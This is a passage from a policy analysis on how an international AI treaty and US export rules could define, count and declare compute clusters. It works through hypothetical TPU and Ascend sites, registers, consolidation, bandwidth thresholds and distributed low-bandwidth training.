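Under the draft, governments must bring clusters that meet the threshold into declared facilities where an international agency can monitor them. Large data centres stay where they are, under private ownership, but owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. The commentary on If Anyone Builds It calls this a modest burden, since cloud customers already use chips remotely.

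The draft's threshold of 16 H100s is based on training time and the price of the chips. The draft allows training runs below 10²² FLOP, permits those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under oversight, and prohibits larger ones. On 8-bit numbers, at half of peak speed, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared group of chips could therefore do a permitted small run, but would find a prohibited one impractical. Few individuals would exceed the threshold by accident, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025.

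The drafters also considered what governments can find. They expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to locate, and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They chose 16 partly because any lower number would be even harder to enforce, and they accept that 16 may already be hard. But they think the limit might have to fall to 8, the figure the book gives as clearly safe, and they leave that decision to the agency. They also suggest that governments could start with the largest sites and work down, though this would give a state more time to hide chips.

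The arithmetic about training time is right for a single group but fails if an evader has many. Twenty-four groups of 16 H100s, working together without losses, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. The condition on joint work bans this even over slow links, but it depends on how the chips are used, and an inspector who finds 16 H100s in a room cannot tell from the hardware whether 23 other rooms are taking part. The memory limit that MIRI added to its own agreement deals with some of these cases by shrinking the groups.

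The draft also needs tighter wording. Read literally, "any set of AI chips" covers 17 H100s in 17 different countries, which would leave the three conditions on networked clusters with no effect. The conditions are evidently meant to apply, since the draft's example of three servers specifies the same building. But the draft does not define "co-located", so a campus with four halls could be one location or four. The bandwidth condition would usually settle such cases, because a single Ironwood chip has four times the required 25 gigabits a second on its slow network.

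### Computing power that customers can reach

The newest definition is in US law. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and is meant to stop companies based in China and other restricted countries from renting access abroad to chips they could not lawfully import. It calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, following a presidential order.

The central provision is a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre where restricted companies can use, or will be able to use, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of the chips concerned. Restricted companies are those that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country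 under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s, which is 47 times the draft treaty's threshold and a small fraction of the executive order's. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, those chips would need more than ten years to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and about a year to train one with 10²⁵. National Law Review notes that the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that BIS never enforced and has since rescinded, would have let each customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

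The rule counts only the computing power that restricted customers can access. Site G holds 340 million TPP, but its count is zero if it has no restricted customers. It crosses the threshold when such a customer can use 326 of its 9,216 chips. A slice of 256 Ironwoods has 9.4 million TPP and stays below the threshold, while a slice of 512 has 18.9 million and exceeds it. The equivalent at Site H would be 962 Ascend chips, or two and a half supernodes, but this is only a comparison of scale because the rule covers only hardware under US export jurisdiction.

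Coverage also depends on where the data centre is. According to National Law Review, the text does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. It makes no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A pod in Finland can therefore need a licence that the same pod, with the same customers, would not need in Ohio.

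BIS's treatment of later changes is the most unusual part for a network whose owner can rewire it. If a data centre changes from a permitted use to a prohibited one, BIS treats the change as a transfer of the chips, which needs its own licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that this holds even if the equipment stays in the same building with the same operator. Google's software could therefore trigger a licence requirement by enlarging a restricted customer's slice from 256 chips to 512 at a site abroad, whereas in the past this requirement arose only when someone moved hardware.

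The rule gives less guidance on how to add up access. The same law firm finds it unclear whether an operator must combine the computing power it provides to separate restricted customers. Two unrelated Chinese companies with 256 Ironwoods each would be below the threshold if counted separately and well above it if combined. TPP is a rate, and the threshold specifies no time period, so a customer with 512 chips for one day appears to count the same as one with 512 chips all year.

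### "Linked data centers"

Since a customer could rent from several buildings, the 12 million TPP can accumulate at one data centre or across "linked data centers". The rule covers "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure" (quoted in National Law Review) and describes the sites as sharing resources and workloads "as a unified whole" (quoted by WilmerHale). The full definition is in § 744.24(d)(2). The accounts that lawyers have published of it give no minimum speed for the link.

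Those accounts differ in wording that a drafter should notice. In Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's summary, the networking must enable the facilities to operate together through sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also joins the three activities with "and", while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) uses "or".

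Which sites count depends on whether the definition joins its criteria with "and" or "or". Suppose two data centres train one model together, each with its own copy of the training data, and never shift jobs between them. They share resources but may not balance workloads, so they might not count under "and" but would under "or". Conversely, cloud companies routinely copy customers' files between data centres as a precaution against fire or power failure. If replicating data were enough, most of a large cloud company's sites worldwide would count as one linked facility, including those that cannot train a model together.

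The summaries also leave open whether the sites must actually work together or only be able to. "Enable" suggests the test is what the infrastructure allows, which is close to attainable size. Katten's version refers to sites that share resources, which describes their present configuration. An operator could change that configuration by switching off its load balancing, but it would have to remove equipment to change what the infrastructure allows. Anyone who borrows the term for a treaty should work from the regulation itself and choose deliberately between these two meanings.

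Lawyers are already advising clients on the network as a compliance matter. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes linked sites as a single pooled resource, which suggests that separating them only on paper would not be enough. How much separation BIS will accept is unknown, because the rule has been in force for only a few weeks and BIS is taking comments until January. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has legal authority for the whole rule, since Congress has not passed a bill that would have explicitly granted power over remote access.

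### Software that keeps clusters small

A March 2026 US draft rule on chip exports would have required software that prevents buyers from joining small purchases into a cluster. The government has since withdrawn the draft.

The draft addressed the problem that a buyer can get around any threshold that applies to one purchase or one site at a time by buying more later. Software can help with this, at least on the fast network. For example, Google's libtpunet traces the links in a slice before each job, so a program can find out how many chips it is working with. A slow network is harder to police because when two groups of chips combine their training updates through ordinary network cards, the traffic can look like any other large data transfer.

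Who controls the software matters more. Nvidia writes much of the software that its customers' chips need, so it could build in a limit that a buyer would have to defeat. Google and Huawei would be limiting machines that they run themselves, so inspectors could trust the limit only as much as they already trusted the operator.

### What rewiring changes

The table applies each definition to the two sites. The last column shows how an operator could change the result without moving a rack.

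| Definition | Threshold | Site G | Site H | Change without moving equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | 10²⁰ operations a second in one data centre, links over 100 Gbit/s | Not a cluster: 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | Not a cluster: 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | Divide the network |
| BIS reporting proposal (2024, never final) | 10²⁰ operations a second, links over 300 Gbit/s | Not a cluster | Not a cluster | Divide the network or slow the links |
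| "Supercomputer" in US export rules | 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, or 100 on 64-bit, in 41,600 cubic feet | Uncertain: depends on the 32-bit rate | Yes: three supernodes are enough | None |
| "Covered chip cluster" in the draft treaty | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Yes: 1,340 times the threshold | Yes: 450 times the threshold | None within one building |
| US rule on remote access (November 2026) | More than 12 million TPP available to restricted companies | Only if they can use 326 chips or more | Outside the rule; 962 chips for comparison | Change the customers' slices or unlink the sites |

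The executive order and the BIS proposal depend most on how the operator wires the site. Suppose Site G grew to five Ironwood pods, which together perform 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Wired as one network, they would be a cluster under the order in either number format. If the operator ran them as three separate networks of two pods, two pods and one, the largest would reach 8.5 × 10¹⁹, and the site would contain no cluster. An official might answer that "connected" includes cables that are in place and switched off, but neither text included that wording.

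The remote-access rule depends on the operator's settings in another way, because the count is based on what each customer can use. This suits the rule's purpose but would be a poor basis for inspecting a treaty declaration, since the count could change several times a day and the evidence for it is in customer contracts and scheduling records.

The supercomputer definition and the draft treaty's co-location condition apply regardless of how the chips are connected, because both depend on where the chips are. As a result, they can group together chips that have nothing to do with one another. If 40 unrelated companies each rented space in one building for a server with eight H100s, the building would have 320 H100-equivalents and be a covered cluster, even if the servers shared no network. The draft does not make clear which of the 40 owners, or the landlord, would be responsible for it.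 If Site H's 24 supernodes were in 24 cities, the co-location condition would sensibly treat each one as a covered cluster in its own right.

Another part of the November rule gives BIS a list of hardware without relying on a definition of a cluster. American-owned companies can receive advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without a licence if the supplier reports every month. According to the National Law Review (2026), each report must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. Changes to the network do not make these reports out of date, but BIS cannot tell from them how many of the listed chips could work on one training run.

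## Choosing the unit: chip, rack, pod, site or owner

A list of chips, like the monthly reports suppliers send to BIS, leaves out the connections between the chips. A list of pods includes the connections but depends on what each maker calls a pod. Operators also keep records by rack, slice and site, and companies know roughly what they own in total, so a drafter has at least seven possible units. The five tests for a declared unit apply to each: an inspector's count, rewiring, splitting, comparison across makers and trade secrets.

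### From one chip to everything a company owns

Chips are the easiest unit to count. Sites G and H each hold 9,216 packages, regardless of how their operators set the switches. Nobody can divide a chip, so splitting a cluster becomes a problem only if the treaty exempts small groups of chips. TPP makes different chip models comparable, and a list of model names and serial numbers reveals little about the chips' design.

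A chip list needs a rule for repairs. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted requires an updated register at least every 90 days, and 14 days' notice and approval before anyone moves an AI chip. If Site G's 2,304 hosts failed at TPU v4's rate of 0.08 per cent of machines a day, almost two would fail each day and about 166 between registers. If technicians replaced every failed host, about 660 chips, or 7 per cent of the pod, would have new serial numbers by the next register. Most repairs probably need no new chips, but the notice rule would delay those that do by two weeks unless it exempted them. The draft treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, so an operator could not leave out chips by calling them faulty.

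Counting racks would give 144 units at Site G and 288 at Site H, or 384 including switch-only racks, but an Ironwood rack has 149 H100-equivalents and a Huawei compute rack has 25. Owners could also leave racks half empty, and both makers keep changing the number of chips in a rack. Racks are more useful for recording where each chip is, because an inspector looking for one serial number needs to know where in the hall to go.

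A slice is close to what a training agreement would cover, since a job usually runs on one slice. But it is the worst unit for a list of hardware, because Site G could hold anywhere from one to 2,304 slices on the same day. Site H's operator could similarly divide each supernode into separate servers. An inspector in the hall would see no boundary between slices, and the list would reveal the size of each customer's jobs.

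Engineers would probably choose the pod or supernode, because link speed drops sharply at its edge. Site G then has one unit and Site H has 24. These counts are stable if the parties count attainable size, but Site G's single unit has 71 times the capacity of each unit at Site H, and the makers decide how large the next pod will be. A training run can also span many pods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites public estimates that Google trained an early version of Gemini on 12 to 19 pods of 4,096 TPUs, or roughly 49,000 to 78,000 chips.

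Hardware could fix the boundary of a pod so that it no longer depends on a product name. One option in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) is to fix a set of chips into a predefined pod, with fast links inside it and severely limited communication with anything outside. Google trains models across several pods, so it would have a strong reason to refuse this restriction.

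A rule that counted everything on one fabric would come closer to measuring what matters, which is how many chips could work on the same run. The same 2025 paper notes that an operator can report some of its training and conceal the rest if verifiers do not know which devices belong to the cluster. But an inspector cannot easily see where a fabric ends. If the word covers only the fast network, Site H has 24 fabrics. If it also covers the data-centre network, Site H may have one, or 24 again after a technician disables some ports. An inspector might have to read the control software to settle the count. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, consider link bandwidth useful for detailed analysis but too complex and variable to be the main trigger for a pause in training.

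Switches are easier to list than fabrics because an inspector can count them and their ports much like chips, although the count does not show which ports the operator is using. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) raised the possibility of regulating high-capacity switches, in case developers learned to train large models on consumer chips with slow links.

A site has a fence, a gate and a power supply, and rewiring does not change the number of sites. An owner could split one by building a second hall across the road with its own power line, so the treaty has to state when two buildings count as one site. A site's total TPP also does not reflect its internal limits, since TPP leaves out the network. A rule that covered all large data centres would also be too broad. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that over 80 per cent of data-centre power goes to work other than AI, and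 they warn that some of these data centres house classified government networks.

Counting all of an owner's chips together would catch a company that splits its cluster between two sites. Ownership is also better documented than location. Koopmanschap and Barten report figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The facilities Epoch AI had identified held only about 3 million chips, or 15 per cent, though it had looked only for large facilities. However, an owner has no physical boundary for an inspector to visit, and the treaty would have to look through subsidiaries to the ultimate parent, as the US remote-access rule does.

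| Unit | Number at Site G | Number at Site H | H100-equivalents per unit, G and H | Can inspectors count it? | Same after rewiring? | Hard to split? | Checkable without trade secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 9,216 | 9,216 | 2.3 and 0.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the treaty exempts none | Yes |
| Rack | 144 | 288 or 384 | 149 and 25 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Slice | 1 to 2,304 | 24 to 1,152 | Varies | No | No | No | No |
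| Pod or supernode | 1 | 24 | 21,500 and 300 | Partly | Yes, at attainable size | Partly: the maker sets the size | Partly |
| Everything on one fabric | 1 | 1 or 24 | 21,500 and 7,300 or 300 | No | No | No | No |
| Site | 1 | 1 | 21,500 and 7,300 | Yes | Yes | Only with a rule on neighbouring buildings | Mostly |
| Owner | Depends on other holdings | Depends on other holdings | Varies | Only from records | Yes | Only if parents count | Mostly; the total may be sensitive |

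Chips and sites do best, but a declarant could list both correctly without revealing whether the chips can work together.

### What eight proposals ask for

In their July 2026 comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten record a chip location registry in seven of the eight proposals, a hardware capacity threshold in three, and consolidation of chips into monitored facilities in only one. Some of these classifications don't seem to fully match the proposals themselves.

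Only the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues has no mark for a registry. But their list of mechanisms includes a "Global Compute Supply Registry", and they also want chain-of-custody records and location checks after sale. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the missing mark may reflect a narrow definition of a location registry. Under a broader definition, all eight proposals include one.

"Registry" also covers quite different schemes. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want to detect two violations, one of which is an unauthorised data centre, such as one that exceeds a limit on computing capacity or networking. They propose tracking advanced chips automatically, rather than through a list that a state submits. Scher and Thiergart would send inspectors to count the chips in data centres and install cameras to ensure that none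 leave. Scher and colleagues want a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, so smaller groups of chips need not appear in it.

Consolidation has only one mark, from Scher and colleagues, but it has more support than that. Scher and Thiergart had already listed centralising and tracking existing chips among the measures that governments should begin early, and suggested tax incentives for universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten also base their analysis on consolidated chips. Most of this support still comes from one institute, MIRI.

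The hardware thresholds in the three proposals are far apart. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10¹⁷ operations a second and prohibit anything above 10¹⁹. Aguirre's limits are ten times as high, at 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰. At an H100's 16-bit speed, the limits from Miotti and colleagues equal about 100 and 10,000 chips, and Aguirre's equal about 1,000 and 100,000. Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring at 16 chips.

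Both example sites would need a licence under Aguirre's limits. Under those of Miotti and colleagues, Site G would be illegal, at 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Site H, at 7.2 × 10¹⁸, would need only a licence. But if 8-bit integer operations count, Site H reaches about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ and would be illegal too. The comparison gives no number format for these limits.

The lower limit set by Miotti and colleagues is also close to the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten find that a facility has no distinctive features visible from outside. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container and uses a type of cooling unit found on 43 per cent of US commercial buildings. Below that size, a government would depend almost entirely on owners' reports and informants.

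### Arguments for registers, consolidation and thresholds

Scher and Thiergart give three reasons to track chips instead of data centres. First, a state can hide a group of 5,000 H100s, which draws about 6 megawatts, and 20 such groups could together do a run that needs 100,000 chips. Even if dividing the run made it 30 per cent more expensive, a state determined to break the agreement could afford it. Second, chips are closer to what the agreement regulates, since inspectors who enter a data centre will be looking for AI chips anyway. Third, the chip supply chain is narrow, with fewer than 20 factories to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a regime that monitors each chip does not automatically weaken when a dangerous run needs fewer chips.

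A register can include chips already in use only if somebody reports or finds them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of these chips have no known owner. Scher and Thiergart conclude that an agreement would benefit from monitoring data-centre construction as well as chips.

The declared site would matter less if chips reported their own location. In the design that Scher and Thiergart describe, a chip exchanges signals with servers around the world, and the response times show roughly where it is. The chip identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. With TPUs, inspectors could be checking the same company that designed the key's protection.

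Scher and colleagues favour consolidating chips at a few sites because they consider today's chips too poorly secured to monitor remotely. They see destroying the existing stock as the only other feasible option for now, and expect adequate security features to take another two to five years to develop. A few sites are also easier to watch, and to disable if a party breaks the agreement.

Consolidation costs small owners the most, and some countries would have to build more data-centre space first. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use eminent domain, which requires it to compensate owners. A government might also not want to make its chips easier for a rival to disable. Moving chips into one hall also makes it possible to connect them with fast cables. If Site H's 24 supernodes came from 24 cities, consolidation would have turned scattered machines into a possible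 cluster, and inspectors would need to know more about the site's network than before.

Consolidation also doesn't establish what the chips are doing. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes two fallbacks for governments that do not trust their monitoring tools. They could demand full visibility into every workload or, as a last resort, disconnect the chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips have no power. Disconnection would make restraint much more expensive because the owners would lose the income from running existing models.

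A threshold exempts small owners and limits the number of places that inspectors must visit. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer thresholds based on operations because these are objective and easy to state. But a threshold must apply to a defined unit. If the unit is a slice or a fabric, the operator can change the result by reconfiguring it in software. If the unit is a site, each of the 20 groups of 5,000 chips stays below a limit of 10,000 chips.

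### Count chips, declare sites, describe networks

These arguments point to a combination in which states would count chips, declare the sites that house them, and describe the fabric as a property of each site. Each entry would also name the owner and its ultimate parent, so that other parties could add up a company's holdings. Scher and colleagues cite arms control precedents for parts of this. The parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty exchanged inventories of their capital ships with the tonnage of each, and START I, the 1991 nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, included an agreement on exchanging coordinates and site diagrams.

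For Sites G and H, the main lines of an entry would look like this:

| Line in the declaration | Site G | Site H |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Address and boundary on a map | Address and boundary on a map |
| Owner and ultimate parent | Named | Named |
| Chips, with serial numbers | 9,216 Ironwood TPUs | 9,216 Ascend 910Cs |
| Total TPP | 340 million | 115 million |
| Most chips on one fast network without new hardware | 9,216 | 384 |
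| Speed per chip inside that network, each way | 600 gigabytes a second | 392 gigabytes a second |
| Speed per chip leaving it, each way | 12.5 gigabytes a second | 50 gigabytes a second |

The last three lines let another government estimate what the site could do. Suppose the 24 supernodes at Site H train copies of a trillion-parameter model and pool their corrections, which take up 2,000 gigabytes. A supernode can send 19,200 gigabytes a second over the data-centre network, so each exchange takes about a tenth of a second under ideal conditions, and Site H could plausibly work as one training cluster. If the last line were 0.5 gigabytes a second, the exchange would take ten seconds, and one large run would be much less attractive.

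The register that Scher and colleagues propose is already close to this. It lists the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in each cluster, and their "associated interconnects". The agreement's definitions do not explain that phrase, so a party could comply by writing only "optical" or "Unified Bus". The register also covers only clusters that meet the definition, so a dispute over which chips are connected could affect whether they are listed.

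In the combined entry, a mistake about the network has a smaller effect, because it misdescribes chips that are already on the list and the other parties still know how many there are and where. A company that divides a site in two produces two entries with the same parent and the same total. Rewiring changes none of the lines, as long as the network lines record attainable size. The network lines are the most likely to reveal trade secrets, and the parties still have to agree on where each site ends.

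The parties would also need a lower limit, or every workstation with one AI chip would count as a site. Scher and colleagues would let groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents stay outside declared facilities if nobody networks them into a larger group or rotates them between sites to avoid monitoring. Because the entries name parent companies, a treaty could apply the limit to each company's total instead. A company with 24 rooms of 16 H100s would then have to declare 384 chips.

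Google and Huawei could probably manage the paperwork, because they already need serial numbers for repairs and stock control. Giving inspectors access would be a bigger burden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the power that 100 H100-equivalents need. Most of them contain few or no AI chips, but with a limit that low, inspectors would need a way to rule them out.

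Several parties might reject the combination. Defence ministries would not want inspectors in classified halls, which is why Scher and Thiergart advise governments against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities. Beijing could object to serial numbers because they might show Washington which restricted Nvidia chips had reached China and through which distributors. Both governments could fear that a list of sites would also serve as a list of targets. START I's agreement on coordinates and diagrams was classified, and governments could likewise exchange the register confidentially. The makers have less to lose from the network lines, since every figure in them for Sites G and H is already public. Advocates of consolidation would find the combination too weak, because it would show inspectors where the chips are without restricting their use.

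### Who declares

Scher and colleagues would require each state party to declare the clusters within its jurisdiction, whoever owns them. Finland would therefore declare an American company's pod in Finland. This gives every chip one responsible government, as long as the host country has joined the agreement. National law then has to determine which company reports to that government.

The operator should declare the hardware, because a tenant who rents slices is badly placed to do so. Tenants come and go, so the list would change daily, and nobody would declare the chips that were between customers. An ordinary tenant also knows little about the hardware outside its slice. Google Cloud's All Capacity mode gives customers full visibility into the topology and health of the hardware they reserve, but that is not necessarily the whole site. Even a tenant's chip count may be wrong, because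 Google's software, like Huawei's, presents each two-die package as two devices.

The tenant can still report its training run. The largest standard Ironwood slice, with 2,048 chips, would reach 10²² FLOP in about 44 minutes and 10²⁴ in about three days if it ran 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of peak speed. Under the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, a state must report runs above the lower figure in advance and prohibit runs above the higher one. This duty covers runs by any entity within the state's jurisdiction. If a Brazilian company rents TPUs in Finland, each government could think that the other should report the run. Requiring both to report would close the gap, and the technical body could match the reports by site and date.

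Declaration is harder when the chips and the building have different owners. Suppose Google installed a pod in another company's hall. The landlord would control the gate and the power supply, while Google would own the chips and operate the switches. If only the landlord had to declare, it might not know what was in a locked room. If only Google had to declare, inspectors would depend on a company that could not let them into the building. Each company can instead declare what it knows. The landlord would declare the site, its tenants and the power each one draws, and the chip owner would declare the chips and the network. A tenant that drew a lot of power but had no declared chips would then stand out. The same division would work for a building shared by 40 owners of single servers.

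A company that buys 24 Huawei supernodes and runs them in its own hall can declare its chips and its site, but it did not design the network and may not know how far the network can grow. Huawei would have to supply the figures for each model, and China, as the maker's home state, could submit them once for all buyers. Each buyer would then add only the number of supernodes and the connections it had installed between them. Google, as both maker and operator, would supply both the network figures and the declaration for its own halls.

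## Writing the rule for a network its owner can rewire

The combined entry counts the most chips that one fast network can connect without new hardware. A treaty could instead count the chips connected on the day of the declaration, or those the owner could connect within a set number of days using spare parts. The count for each of Site H's supernodes is never more than 384, but for Site G it could be 320 or 9,216.

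### One pod under three rules

Suppose a treaty borrowed the 12 million TPP threshold from the US remote-access rule and applied it to every group of chips on one fast network. If the treaty counted configured size, Google could divide Site G's pod into slices that each fall below the threshold, without moving any equipment. A slice of five cubes has 320 Ironwood chips, and 320 × 36,912 is about 11.8 million TPP. The pod's 144 cubes would make 28 of these slices, and the remaining four cubes would make a 256-chip slice with 9.4 million TPP. Site G would have 340 million TPP in operation and would not have to declare any of it.

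Google could rejoin the cubes as soon as the inspectors left. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40 per cent of peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a 320-chip slice would take about 20 days to reach that limit, and the whole pod would take about 16 hours.

Google might not have to rejoin the slices. A 320-chip slice has about 66,000 gigabytes of fast memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model and its intermediate results. Each slice could train its own copy of the model and pool corrections with the others over the data-centre network. A slice can send 4,000 gigabytes a second on that network, so sending its 2,000 gigabytes of corrections would take about half a second under ideal conditions. All 28 slices could work on one training run while the declaration remained accurate.

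A rule on attainable size gives 9,216 however Google arranges the slices. It also matches how the engineers see the machine. Zu and colleagues describe a whole TPU v4 pod as one domain in which any two chips can exchange data directly, even though each job has only its own links. The definition needs some care, because "without installing new hardware" leaves room for argument about ports and cables. Three additions would settle most disputes:

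- Cables and ports that are in place count, even if the operator has switched them off.
- Limits that the operator's software sets do not count.
- Spare ports count if the operator could connect an installed rack to them with cable it has on site.

The third addition is a small step towards the remaining rule, which would count whatever the owner could join within, say, 90 days using parts it already holds. This rule matters for a half-built machine, such as a TPU v4 pod with all 48 switches, 32 cubes in the hall and 32 more in a warehouse. Its attainable size is 2,048 chips today and could be 4,096 after a few weeks of work.

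| Case | Configured size | Attainable size | Within 90 days, using spare parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site G as 28 slices of five cubes | 320 | 9,216 | 9,216 |
| Site G as one slice | 9,216 | 9,216 | 9,216 |
| Site H, each supernode whole | 384 | 384 | 384 |
| Site H, each supernode divided into servers | 8 | 384 | 384 |
| TPU v4 pod, half installed and half in storage | 2,048 or less | 2,048 | 4,096 |

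The 90-day rule is appealing but hard to apply, because it depends on information the owner holds, such as stock lists, delivery contracts and the number of technicians. The period is also hard to choose. Nuclear inspectors match their timetable to how quickly a state could turn material into a weapon, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within a month and of low-enriched uranium within a year. By the same logic, the periods here would have to be very short, because Site G could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 68 days, between two quarterly registers.

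Attainable size is a better legal test than configured size. The chip register already lists racks in storage, so the 90-day rule would add only spare switches and fibre, and requiring notice before those are installed would achieve the same thing with fewer disputes. Configured size would be meaningful only with constant monitoring of the switches, and a drafter willing to require that could require monitoring of the training instead.

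In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried another way to stop sellers from designing products just under a limit. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, chips that stay below the new threshold but "contravene the original intention of the rule" may fall into a grey zone where the seller must notify the government in advance. A grey zone would not fix a rule based on configured size. If the zone began at 10 million TPP, Google could divide Site G into 36 slices of four cubes, each with 9.4 million TPP, and still use every cube. Under a rule based on attainable size, an operator would have to leave out hardware to get below the zone.

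### Thresholds of 25, 100 and 300 gigabits a second

The size a cluster can reach depends on what "joined" means, and drafters have usually defined it by link speed. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website sets the threshold at 25 gigabits a second, the 2023 executive order set it at 100, and the reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 set it at 300.

All three thresholds are far below the speed of the fast network. Zu and colleagues report that each TPU v4 chip has six links, each carrying 50 gigabytes a second in each direction, for a total of 2.4 terabits (2,400 gigabits) a second each way. Ironwood has 4.8 terabits a second, which is 192 times the lowest threshold and 16 times the highest. The choice of threshold therefore doesn't affect whether a pod is one machine and matters only for the data-centre network.

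| Connection | Gigabits a second, each way | Over 25 | Over 100 | Over 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood chip, fast network | 4,800 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ascend 910C, fast network | 3,136 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TPU v4 chip, fast network | 2,400 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One optical link between Ironwood cubes | 800 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ascend 910C, data-centre network | 400 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ironwood host with four chips, data-centre network | 400 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
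| TPU v5p host with four chips, data-centre network | 200 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ironwood chip, data-centre network | 100 | Yes | No | No |
| TPU v5p chip, data-centre network | 50 | Yes | No | No |

The results in the lower rows depend on whether "machine" means a chip or a host, so a clause that doesn't define the word could lead to a dispute. An operator can also change these results by setting its network ports to a lower speed. The clause should therefore refer to the highest speed the installed ports support.

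The remote-access rule of November 2026 uses no numbers. Its test is whether linked data centres work "as a unified whole", as quoted in The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This test does not go out of date when links get faster, but it gives an inspector nothing to measure. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects companies to find it technically hard to apply and advises them to document their method.

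A bandwidth threshold is still useful for finding the edge of the fast network. In the machines described so far, each chip has between 2,400 and about 9,600 gigabits a second on the fast network and between 50 and 400 on the data-centre network. A clause that put the edge between the two ranges, at 1,000 gigabits a second per chip, would give 9,216 chips for Site G and 384 for each supernode at Site H, without using the words "pod" or "supernode". Nvidia already sells network cards that run at 800 gigabits a second, so the gap is narrowing and the parties would need to review the figure every year or two.

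The low threshold can instead help decide when two buildings are one site. If two halls with the same parent company count as one site whenever the installed equipment can carry more than 25 gigabits a second between them, the owner gains little from separating them. Ordinary cloud data centres exchange far more than that for other reasons, so the rule would be too broad unless it applied only to buildings within a fixed distance of each other. More distant sites would be declared separately under the same parent.

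None of these thresholds can establish that two groups of chips are unable to train one model together, and recent experiments have made that claim much harder to defend.

### Training over slow links

In conventional training, copies of a model pool their corrections after every step. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site train its own copy for many steps and send the others only the accumulated change. Sites that pool their changes every 100 steps need about a hundredth as much bandwidth on average. They can cut bandwidth further by rounding the numbers more coarsely or sending only the largest changes.

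Prime Intellect, a US company, used this approach for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained in late 2024 on up to 112 H100s at once, spread over three continents. According to its technical report, pooling every 100 steps and sending 8-bit numbers cut the traffic by a factor of 400. The chips spent 83 per cent of their time computing when the machines were on several continents and 96 per cent when all were in the United States, and lost the rest to slow links.

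*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard et al., 2025) improved the method by sending the parameters in portions while training continued, which avoids a large burst of traffic at the end of each round. It reported similar quality with about a hundredth of the bandwidth on models with billions of parameters. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles et al., 2025) tested the method on models of up to 10 billion parameters and found that it compared better with conventional training as models grew, although quality fell somewhat with more copies of the model.

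Two runs in 2026 went further. *Covenant-72B* describes a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. They compressed the data in each exchange roughly 150-fold, and the model performed about as well as centrally trained models that used similar amounts of computation. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo* reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The training was more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronised training on the same links.

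Google's four regions were connected at no more than a fifth of the lowest threshold in any of the three texts. Under the draft treaty, only the condition on joint work would have made them count as one cluster, and inspectors cannot detect joint work by looking at hardware.

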